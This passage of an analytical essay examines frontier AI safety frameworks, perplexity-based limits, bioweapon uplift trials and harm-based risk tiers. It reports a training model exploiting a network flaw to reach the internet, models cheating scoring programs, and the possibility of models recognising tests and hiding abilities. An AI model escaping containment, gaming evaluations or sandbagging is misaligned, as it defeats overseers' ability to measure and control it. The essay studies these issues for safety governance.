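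OpenAI had no finished safeguards for the next tier up, the same problem that led Anthropic to abandon its presumption. OpenAI dealt with this by adopting the parts of the tier that it could put into practice within weeks.

### Changes since August

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said the company was working on a framework to codify such practices. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November include no new edition of the Preparedness Framework, so the 2025 text was apparently still in force.

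On 20 September a model in training used a flaw in the network's settings to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report by IT之家. This pause stopped more work than the Critical designation did. OpenAI can recognise an escape as soon as it finds one, but it took weeks to decide whether Astra had crossed a threshold.

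OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a three-stage review process. A model starts in isolated research systems, then goes to employees, and finally to customers. Each move requires a safety review. Models are trained without live internet access, and reviewers consider whether the combined protections suit the model's abilities and the access it will have.

These reviews put more of the burden of proof on the people who want to move a model forward. They also partly make up for the measurability criterion, since general doubts about a model's behaviour can keep it in isolation even if no test measures the danger. But OpenAI still decides whether its own evidence is sufficient, and it says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review such decisions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four outside organisations, Apollo Research,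 METR, Transluce and Goodfire, will get access to internal models and records, and that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

### Limits based on perplexity

On 22 November Pachocki proposed that AI developers agree on common limits and promise not to cross them until they could understand and monitor their models better. He wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI tracks its logarithm:

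log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. A better model gives the right token a higher probability and so gets a lower score. If p were always 50%, the score would be about 0.69.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on OpenAI's main set of texts, according to Free Press Journal. OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appear at scores below 0.8. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.7 and 0.68, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

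The Preparedness Framework's measurability criterion requires a test for a particular danger before the framework sets a threshold. A limit on perplexity would reverse this logic by covering dangers that nobody has named, on the grounds that earlier models gained unexpected abilities as their perplexity fell. It would also go further than the worst-case rule, which requires someone to describe a causal path to the harm.

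Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a basis for tiers. Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. A developer could therefore make a model considerably more dangerous through later training without approaching the limit. OpenAI's figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

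OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each threshold, and that the first test should be whether people can still monitor the models. They argued that developers need shared standards because a careful company otherwise falls behind its rivals, and cited what OpenAI had lost by pausing in September.

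The proposal would put the burden of proof on developers more clearly than the Preparedness Framework does, but it is far from a working policy. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) noted that Pachocki had not specified the milestone, how it would be measured, or who would verify it. The 30 November post also left enforcement open. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quoted a post in which Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

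## Whether capability estimates can justify a lower tier

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind give a model lighter safeguards if it does badly enough on tests of virology or hacking. They need an argument that a low score justifies a lower tier, because the score measures the model's ability and the tier is supposed to reflect its danger.

### From capability to harm

For someone to cause a disaster by misusing a model, five things have to happen:

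1. Somebody wants to cause the harm and has the time, money and materials to try.
2. That person makes an attempt and turns to the model for help.
3. The model's safeguards fail to stop them.
4. The model gives help that makes a real difference.
5. The attempt succeeds.

A capability test mainly measures how much a model could help someone cause harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that risk also depends on how many malicious people there are, how able and willing they are, and how well society has prepared.

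The steps can be put into a formula. Let N be the number of serious attempts a year by people who turn to the model, f the chance that its safeguards fail, s₀ the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model and s₁ the chance that it succeeds with the model's help. Then

extra successful attacks a year = N × f × (s₁ − s₀)

Nobody has a good figure for N. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes successful biological attacks as exceedingly rare, partly because people who want to commit one seldom have the expertise. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who fears that AI will give that expertise to people who have only the motive. If he is right, a more capable model raises N as well as s₁, because people who would never have attempted an attack may now try.

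A low capability estimate can still justify a lower tier. If the model adds nothing to an attacker's chances, s₁ − s₀ is zero, so the product is zero however many attackers there are and however weak the safeguards. A high estimate is much less conclusive, because a model could teach virology very well and still add almost no risk if no one uses it for an attack.

This argument from inability depends on four conditions:

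- Every serious route to the harm through the model needs the ability that was tested.
- The testers drew out the model's full ability.
- Later tools and techniques will not raise that ability much.
- The threshold is low enough that a model below it adds little risk.

Most of the public evidence on these conditions comes from biology.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Earlier studies of uplift in a working laboratory had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, who took part in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The rest could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched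 off.

The three core tasks were to keep human cells growing over several generations, join pieces of DNA into two specified rings, and use cells to produce a harmless virus. Together, these tasks resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

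Of the 77 people with AI, four completed all three core tasks (5.2%). Of the 76 without it, five did (6.6%).

The AI group did better on parts of the work. In it, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, and more of its members got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the tasks, including two simpler ones, and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

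### "No significant difference" is not a bound near zero

The main result does not rule out uplift from the models, because only nine people finished the core tasks, and so few successes are compatible with a wide range of effects. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two groups' completion rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. At the upper end, AI would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%.

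Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes, with completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They later calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, expresses "some confidence" that the models had no large effect, but notes that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result.

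How big would a trial need to be? Suppose AI truly has no effect and a fraction p of each group finishes. To have a 90% chance of showing that AI adds less than d to the completion rate, each group needs roughly

n = 10.5 × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

people, using a 95% interval. With p at 6.6%, ruling out an increase of 10 percentage points takes about 130 people per group. To rule out an increase of one point takes about 13,000. The trial had 76 or 77 per group and cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors.

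A trial like this can therefore exclude a very large uplift, but no affordable trial will exclude a small one.

### Small uplifts over several steps

A small uplift matters more if it applies to every step of a long task. In an invented example, a project has five steps, and a novice without AI has a 30% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. The table shows what happens if AI multiplies the chance of success at every step by the same amount.

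| Effect of AI on each step | Success per step | Success on all five | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 times | 22% | 0.05% | 0.2 times |
| None | 30% | 0.24% | 1 |
| 1.4 times | 42% | 1.3% | 5.4 times |
| 2.62 times | 79% | 30% | 123 times |

An interval that looks fairly modest for one task becomes very wide when multiplied across five. The overall gain is limited, though, because no probability can exceed one. If novices already completed each of the five steps half the time, AI could at most double the success rate per step, so the overall gain could be at most 32-fold (2⁵).

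The figure of 123 is far too pessimistic as a forecast. It assumes that every step is at the top of the interval at once, which is much less likely than one step being there. It also assumes that success at each step is independent, but people in the trial differed a lot in ability, and those who finished one task were more likely to finish the next.

Hong and colleagues' statistical model allowed for this. It estimated an uplift of 1.32 times for the three core tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, whereas multiplying three uplifts of 1.42 together would give about 2.9. So the uplift did not compound as simply as the example assumes. One likely reason is that the few people able to finish everything would have done well at the individual tasks anyway, which left AI less room to help them. But the example still shows why a company cannot assume that a low uplift on one task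 means a low uplift on a whole project.

### How much of the ability did the test draw out?

Novices gain far more from AI on written and computer-based problems than in laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, given up to 13 hours for such problems, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

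The models often did even better on their own than when novices used them. On a set of difficult troubleshooting questions about virology, experts scored 22% and novices with AI scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%, about twice as high as the novices with AI.

A company deciding on a tier is safer using the higher figure. The novice's 28% fairly measures what an untrained person got from a model at the time of the test, but people get better at using tools with practice, and an attacker with months to spare has good reason to learn.

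The laboratory trial may have underestimated uplift in the same way. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of sick cells or a failed reaction might have helped a model diagnose the problem. However, Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. This makes it less likely that the novices simply needed to ask more questions, though it is weaker evidence about whether better questions would have helped.

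### Bad advice, newer models and robot laboratories

The models caused some of the failures. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the trial's transcripts for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Their summary illustration contrasts a mid-2025 model, which recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way of joining them, with a 2026 model that gets both right.

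How long the trial's result stays useful depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked manual skill, a better chatbot would not help them much, but if they failed because a chatbot told them to order the wrong DNA, the result may not hold for its successor. Both kinds of failure probably occurred, and nobody has published figures that separate them well enough to predict how novices would do with a current model. The reanalysis that Rodriguez and colleagues published in November 2026 still relied on the 2025 transcripts.

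METR observes that AI companies launched four new frontier models during the trial. A company usually has days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while this study took a team of four more than a year.

New equipment can also help an existing model achieve more. Buntz (2026) reports in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory. The model designed more than 36,000 experiments, the robots carried them out, and the cost of making a test protein fell to 40% below the previous record. The biggest improvement came after the team gave the model access to the internet, a computer and data analysis software, though the team also improved some of its materials at the same time.

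GPT-5 was also one of the models in the trial by Hong and colleagues, during its last two weeks. The two studies measured very different things, and Ginkgo's experts chose the goal and set the limits of the experiments. But a person doesn't need manual skill to pipette if a robot does it. An attacker would still have to find a robotic laboratory that accepted the work, so a company that counts on attackers lacking manual skill is relying on how well those laboratories check their customers.

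### Models that cheat or recognise a test

Using a capability estimate to justify a lower tier assumes that testers can measure what the model did. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

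When a model cheats by tricking the scoring program, the attempt is hard to score because it doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a success exaggerates what the model can do, but counting it as a failure may understate its ability. Suppose a policy set its threshold at 40 hours, or one working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below the threshold if cheating attempts counted as failures and far above it if they counted as successes.

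Deliberate failure is a worse problem for the argument from inability, because it produces the low score that earns a lower tier. To fail deliberately, a model would first have to recognise that it is being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. In random pairs with one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the test transcript the higher probability 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Recognising a test removes one obstacle to failing it on purpose, but doesn't show that a model would do so.

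Repeating a capability test doesn't rule out a model that hides its ability. Suppose, with invented figures, that before testing there is a 90% chance that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a 9% chance that it has the ability and will show it, and a 1% chance that it has the ability and will hide it. A low score eliminates the second possibility, so the chance that the model has the ability falls from 10% to 1 in 91, or about 1.1%. Running the test a thousand more times would leave the figure at 1.1%, because a model that hides the ability gets the same result as one that lacks it.

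Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that a reassuring result may be evidence of deception. In this example, such a result barely raises the chance that the model is hiding something, from 1% to 1.1%, and does so only because it eliminates another possibility. A low score is therefore almost no evidence against an ability the model would hide, though it is good evidence against one the model would show.

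To get below 1.1%, the tester needs a method that affects models that have the ability differently from models that lack it. One such method is to train the model further on the task and reward it for success, because a model that already has the ability is likely to improve much faster than one that has to learn it from scratch.

### Routes that avoid the missing ability

A test of one ability can't set an upper limit on the risk if an attacker can do without that ability or get it elsewhere. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, warns that people may combine several models, each below the threshold. One model might plan the work and another interpret photographs of the results. An attacker can also hire a technician to supply an ability the models lack.

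Hong and colleagues tested only whether AI could help novices in a laboratory. In its account of their trial, METR points out that a trial with experts working on a new weapon would be a separate and much harder study, because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define.

People who doubt that AI adds much risk can point to hands-on laboratory skill, a good candidate for an ability that every route to a bioweapon needs and no chatbot can supply. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera describes how biologists learn by practicing under a mentor. Even moving a liquid with a pipette depends on the angle of the tip, the thickness of the liquid and the temperature of the room, and students sometimes try more than 50 times before it works. Olvera adds in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that the probabilities of completing each step multiply. Seven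 steps with a 50% chance each give less than a 1% chance overall, so an attacker who gets help with a few of them is still very likely to fail.

The arithmetic supports a lower tier if AI helps with only a few steps. When each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the overall chance is 0.8%. Raising two of them to 70% increases the overall chance to 1.5%, but raising all seven to 70% increases it to 8%, about ten times the original chance. The dispute is therefore about how many of the steps really depend on hands-on skill.

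Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity experts rely too much on this barrier. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio, they say the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational skills.

The laboratory trial has results that support both sides. More than half of the novices without AI managed to keep human cells growing, a task that experts had expected to be hard for anyone without a mentor. Yet over 90% of each group, with and without AI, failed to complete the three core tasks, and these leave out much of what a weapon would require, including obtaining the materials and releasing the pathogen. The trial also gave the novices only eight weeks, while an attacker could practise for years.

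### Where to put the threshold

Even a perfect test of ability can put a model in the wrong tier if the threshold is in the wrong place. In the five-step project described earlier, a novice succeeds 0.24% of the time without AI and 1.3% of the time with it, an uplift of 5.4 times. A policy that required stronger safeguards only for an uplift of at least ten times would leave this model in the lower tier.

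If 100 people a year attempt an attack with the model's help and the safeguards always fail, the model adds about one successful attack a year, which is disastrous. If there is one such attempt every ten years, the model adds about a 0.1% chance of a successful attack each year. The model and its capability score are the same in both cases. Only the number of attempts differs, and no test of the model can measure that.

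Koessler and colleagues argue that companies mostly ask whether an ability could lead to great harm and ignore how likely that harm is, so their thresholds may be too strict. As the example shows, a threshold can also be too loose if it is set without considering N, the number of attempts. Under the worst-case rule, a company would set the threshold by assuming as many attempts as the evidence allows.

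One survey suggests that people connect uplift only loosely with harm. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters and experts in biosecurity and virology about the laboratory trial. The respondents' median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would finish, about five times the true figure. They also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after they learned that AI had helped much less than they expected.

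When Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a later trial in which AI raised the completion rate from 5% to 25%, their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak rose to 0.7%. The fivefold increase in laboratory completions only about doubled the forecast risk, presumably because the forecasters thought other obstacles would remain. But the extra 0.4 percentage points is eight times the break-even probability of 0.05% in the earlier invented example, so on these figures the stronger safeguards would easily be worth their cost.

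Neither side should rely heavily on those figures. The middle half of the first estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, and nobody can use a track record to show that they are good at forecasting events this rare.

### The case for relying on tests of ability

Companies rely on capability because they can measure it before releasing a model, whereas they can't test how many terrorists there will be next year. Koessler and colleagues would prefer in principle to set limits on risk itself, but they advise companies to base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds because risk estimates are so unreliable.

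Inability can also be very strong evidence that a model isn't dangerous. METR notes that models did worse than experts on biology tests until early 2025, which helped companies rule out danger. This reasoning was sound because answering a written question is easier than guiding a stranger through weeks of laboratory work, and a model that fails at the easier task will almost certainly fail at the harder one. People have been able to experiment with OpenAI's early model GPT-2 since 2019, and nobody has made it useful for virology. It would be silly to keep GPT-2 in a high tier just because no test can prove that it lacks dangerous capabilities.

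The laboratory trial has some of the same strength. Hong and colleagues gave the novices a fully equipped laboratory, a materials list that included the right ones, models without safety classifiers and simplified versions of some tasks. An attacker working alone would have none of these advantages except perhaps the models. If AI helped novices little in such favourable conditions, it presumably helped would-be attackers little in mid-2025. By then the written tests no longer offered such reassurance, because OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions.

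### The case that companies are too confident

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examines the 2023 and 2025 policies of five AI developers. They published it through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI, but they speak only for themselves. They mainly object that none of the policies estimates total risk, including risk from dangers nobody has thought of, so the policies imply a confidence the developers have not justified. They also object that several developers treat a test result as the most a model can do, when it is only a lower bound.

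They illustrate the habit they object to by adding missing words to the policies. Where Google DeepMind refers to models that "pose risks of severe harm", they insert "we assess to" before "pose". The insertion matters because the original wording sounds as if it covers every dangerous model, when the safeguards apply only to models the company has found to be dangerous and not to any it missed.

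Collman and colleagues want every developer to quantify such gaps, including the chance of missing a dangerous ability. The 1.1% in the example about hidden abilities is the kind of figure they want. They accept that such a figure may be a guess, but argue that a written guess is better than an unstated assumption that the risk is negligible.

They are right about the lower bound, and their point about missed dangers applies to all the conditions in the argument from inability. Their remedy is less convincing. The 1.1% came entirely from an invented starting guess of 1%, and a company that wants a lower tier can start with a smaller number. Publishing the guess would usefully let outsiders challenge it, but would not make it a supported probability. The worst-case rule handles the same ignorance without requiring a number, by leaving the model in the higher tier.

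Capability tests can justify a lower tier if they leave a margin for error, so the criticism also goes too far if it means that no test ever can. Engineers load a bridge well beyond what they expect it to carry, but never to its absolute limit. A developer can similarly give testers better tools and more time than an attacker is likely to have, and require a score well below the threshold. Kasirzadeh recommends larger margins at the higher tiers, where the developer would have to prove that the model is safe.

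### Evidence that would be enough

The evidence is fairly easy to gather for a weak model. If the model fails basic questions about viruses, even with good tools and after further training on similar questions, it can't guide a novice through much harder work. This is enough to justify a lower tier, even though no one can estimate the number of attackers.

A model that outperforms experts on written tests needs a stronger case for a lower tier. Its developer would have to identify something that every credible route to the harm requires and that the model cannot provide, and let outside experts search for a route that doesn't require it. Skilled users would then have to try to get that help from a version without safeguards and from another version trained further on the task. An outside team should repeat the most important tests. Such independent checks may be rare. Navaie looked at ten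 papers on making AI systems safe and found none that cited an independent check of its main claim, though the sample is small and only one person classified the papers.

The developer would also have to use the upper end of the measured range, not the average, and add a margin for better tools. The estimate should have an expiry date, since new tools can give a model new abilities even if the model itself hasn't changed.

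The laboratory trial does not meet this standard, even for the models it tested. Its interval includes a substantial uplift, its participants were not skilled users, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating it as a worst-case estimate. Under the worst-case rule, those models would belong in the higher tier unless other evidence set a low enough upper bound on the risk. Being placed there would not mean they were dangerous. Most forecasters had expected a larger effect than the trial found, so it was reasonable for them to worry a little less afterwards.

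METR proposes a compromise for companies that can't wait a year for each answer. Researchers would run large trials about twice a year, and companies would rely on quicker tests in between. Companies would also develop safeguards before a trial showed they were needed, because good classifiers take months to build. METR limits the proposal to decisions a company can reverse, which excludes publishing a model's weights.

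## Proposals to set AI tiers by estimated harm

The main alternative to the worst-case rule is to estimate each model's expected harm, publish the uncertainty with the estimate, and place the model in a tier accordingly. This requires estimating how many people will attempt an attack, how often the model's safeguards will fail, and how much damage a successful attack would do, none of which a capability test measures.

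### Working back from a limit on risk

Koessler and colleagues brought this idea to AI in 2024 from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it will accept. It then traces the paths from a model's abilities to the harm and sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would pass that limit.

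The earlier formula for extra successful attacks, N × f × (s₁ − s₀), can be used for this calculation. Suppose a regulator will accept one extra attack in a thousand years, or 0.001 a year. If one person a year makes a serious attempt with the model's help, and the safeguards fail one time in ten, then

0.001 = 1 × 0.1 × (s₁ − s₀)

so the model may raise an attacker's chance of success by at most one percentage point. If ten people a year make an attempt, the limit falls to a tenth of a point. The capability threshold therefore depends directly on a number that nobody knows.

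For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. A company with good reasons to distrust a risk estimate could keep its capability threshold, even if the estimate suggests that the threshold is too loose. This is sensible while estimates are poor, but it also lets a company ignore an estimate it dislikes.

Other industries have had to decide how much risk is acceptable. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those figures, operators typically have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

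Regulators can also be stricter about large accidents than expected harm alone would require. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit is one in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills ten people, one in 10 million for 100 deaths and one in a billion for 1,000. Expected deaths at the limit therefore fall from one per 10,000 years to one per million years as accidents get larger. A limit of this kind would treat a rare disaster more strictly than a common small accident with the same expected harm.

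Regulators disagree widely about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which acceptable probabilities for an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. So two regulators with the same perfect estimate of a model's risk could still put it in different tiers.

Whoever sets the limit also has to decide what it covers. American regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three rocket launch hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast). They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. AI policies raise the same issue across companies. If ten companies each stay just under a limit, the public bears nearly ten times the risk that the limit seems to allow.

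### The Oxford memo's order of preference

Caputo and colleagues, whose June 2025 memo followed a meeting of experts convened in Oxford, put more trust in numbers. They define tiers by expected harm and recommend three methods in order of preference:

1. Estimate the likelihood and severity of harm in numbers wherever possible.
2. If the nature of the risk makes that impossible, choose a set of representative scenarios. The complete scenario marks the top tier, and partial versions mark the lower ones.
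3. If scenarios don't work either, sort models by capability.

This is nearly the opposite of Koessler and colleagues' advice to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. The two groups differ partly on timing, since both want to rely more on numbers as the methods improve.

Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is a good place to start estimating harm. Companies and governments already record many attacks, which gives a baseline for measuring any increase. Minor harms will also probably come before major ones, because attackers will find the easy flaws in weak systems first. The harm from losing control of an AI system is much harder to estimate, because the possible outcomes vary so much.

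Scenarios suit harms that build up gradually, such as damage to public information. But if a "partial" scenario means harm that has already begun to appear, a model that poses a pandemic risk could stay in a low tier until people were ill.

The memo also describes a risk budget. A company estimates a model's risk, then applies enough safeguards from a menu with measured effects to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. This gives the company a reason to invent cheaper and better safeguards. But Caputo and colleagues add that if attackers can remove or get around the safeguards, an extremely capable model may belong in the unacceptable tier whatever the company does.

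### A borderline model under a safety buffer

Because measurement will always be uncertain, Caputo and colleagues propose a safety buffer at each boundary between tiers. The buffer would be wider where measurement error is larger and at higher tiers, where a company that wants a smaller buffer would have to meet a higher burden of proof.

They give no formula, but an invented example shows how a buffer differs from the worst-case rule. Suppose a policy uses their four sample tiers (acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable), and the "dangerous" tier begins at an expected harm of $1 billion a year. A company estimates that its new model will cause $400 million a year in damage through cyberattacks. The worst credible harm is a long nationwide power failure, which is severe enough for the "unacceptable" tier.

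One simple way to set the buffer is to divide the $1 billion boundary by the likely error in the estimate.

| Accuracy of the $400 million estimate | Boundary after the buffer | Tier with the buffer | Tier with the worst-case rule and no buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data show it is within a factor of 2 | $500 million | Risky | Risky |
| Data show it is within a factor of 5 | $200 million | Dangerous | Risky |
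| Nobody knows | Cannot be calculated | Undecided | Unacceptable |

If the estimate is accurate to within a factor of two, the true figure is at most $800 million, and the model stays in the "risky" tier with or without the buffer. If the estimate could be off by a factor of five, the true figure could be $2 billion, so the buffer moves the model to a higher tier. Without the buffer, the model would stay in the "risky" tier, because the worst-case rule doesn't apply when evidence supports the estimate. If nobody knows how wrong the estimate is, the buffer can't be calculated, and only the worst-case rule can determine the tier.

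A policy can therefore use buffers for errors of known size and the worst-case rule for the rest. But a company can avoid the worst-case rule by guessing the size of an unknown error. A guess of five would put this model in the "dangerous" tier instead of the "unacceptable" one. Honest analysts can also make this mistake. For example, the 1975 Reactor Safety Study greatly understated its error bounds.

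The Berkeley recommendations are similar. Raman and colleagues want thresholds with adequate margins of safety, comparisons with a suitable base case, and a mapping from the likelihood of each intolerable outcome to its severity. They also advise adding qualitative assessments to the numbers. They acknowledge that estimates for rare or new catastrophes involve debatable assumptions and may give only a very broad range instead of a clear threshold. They therefore recommend aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds. This is reasonable advice for setting thresholds, but it doesn't help much in classifying a model whose estimated range covers every tier.

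### From company thresholds to dollars

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to put numbers on AI tiers. It proposes a common minimum for all companies, though any company could be stricter. The minimum is meant to reduce the pressure on a company with strict thresholds to match a rival with loose ones.

The existing thresholds are hard to compare. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to additional expected harm at a severe scale, while OpenAI's describes what a model can do. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its 2025 policy named them as a possible danger but put off setting a threshold, and the February 2026 rewrite dropped the category. Anterola and colleagues convert such wording into expected harm using six steps that Malcolm Murray and colleagues published in 2025:

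1. Define scenarios by attacker, target and method.
2. Build a model of how each attack leads to harm.
3. Estimate the harm without AI.
4. Choose a test score that indicates how dangerous a model is.
5. Estimate how much AI adds.
6. Combine the results.

For each type of attack, the expected annual harm is the number of attempts a year multiplied by the chance of success and the damage per success. In a ransomware attack, for example, criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. For such attacks on large companies, Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, a 50% success rate and $4 million in damage per success, which comes to $100 billion a year.

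They then assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released to a limited group in April 2026, would lead to 10% more attempts if anyone could use it. They take the success rate of these extra attempts from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the model tried to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It succeeded in six of ten trials, so

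5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

in added harm a year. Repeating this for ten types of attack gives a total of $67.9 billion. The total without AI is $500 billion, an outside estimate of the yearly cost of cybercrime, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

The last part of the calculation adjusts for who can use the model. The table shows the result for each form of release.

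| Who can use the model | Added harm per year | Range for a baseline of $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with published weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's servers | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| The company's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

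Anterola and colleagues use a California law's threshold for catastrophic damage, $1 billion, as a reference point. To stay below it, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if the model were public (1 ÷ 67.9). The comparison is loose because the law refers to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes.

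### How much the $67.9 billion can support

Anterola and colleagues call most of their inputs illustrative priors, meaning their own starting guesses. They published the whole calculation, so readers can see which guesses matter.

The measured ability has little effect on the total. About $50 billion comes from phishing, email fraud and other common attacks, which the test on the simulated network did not measure. By this calculation, a model that failed every trial on the network would still add $49.9 billion a year.

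They also reach two success rates for the same kind of network attack, 8.4% from multiplying estimates for its separate stages and 60% from the test. They acknowledge this sevenfold gap as an open question. If the lower rate is right, the contribution from attacks on large companies falls from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

Other choices make the total too low or too high. The $12 billion for ransomware counts only the extra attempts, as if existing criminals gained nothing from the model. If 60% of all 55,000 attempts succeeded, the damage would be $132 billion, an increase of $32 billion. But the calculation also leaves out defenders who use AI to find and repair flaws. If defensive AI prevented 75% of the added harm from common attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

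The conclusion about public release doesn't require the $67.9 billion estimate to be accurate. With a baseline of $500 billion, the added harm would be under $1 billion only if the model increased cybercrime by less than 0.2%. Someone can reasonably doubt the estimate and still think an increase of at least 0.2% is likely.

The result for vetted customers is much less certain. It depends on guesses about how many attackers would get past the vetting, such as 0.1% of the least skilled and 9% of states. If the true figures were a little over three times as high, the added harm would exceed $1 billion. The estimate therefore gives better grounds for putting a public model in a high tier than for moving a model limited to vetted customers to a lower tier.

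### A minimum threshold for hacking

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model with a fixed computing budget can complete the whole attack on the simulated network at a rate distinguishable from zero. This minimum threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures. They propose higher thresholds for finding unknown flaws without human help and for breaking into well-defended targets.

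No model completed the attack before 2026. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten trials, and OpenAI applied its safeguards for High models. Mythos Preview did better, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so the model triggered no requirement under it. The common minimum would have covered both models.

Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, to prevent one lucky trial from deciding the matter. The requirement doesn't prevent that with the exact method they name, because a single success always puts the lower end above zero. For example, one success in ten trials gives a lower end of about 0.25%.

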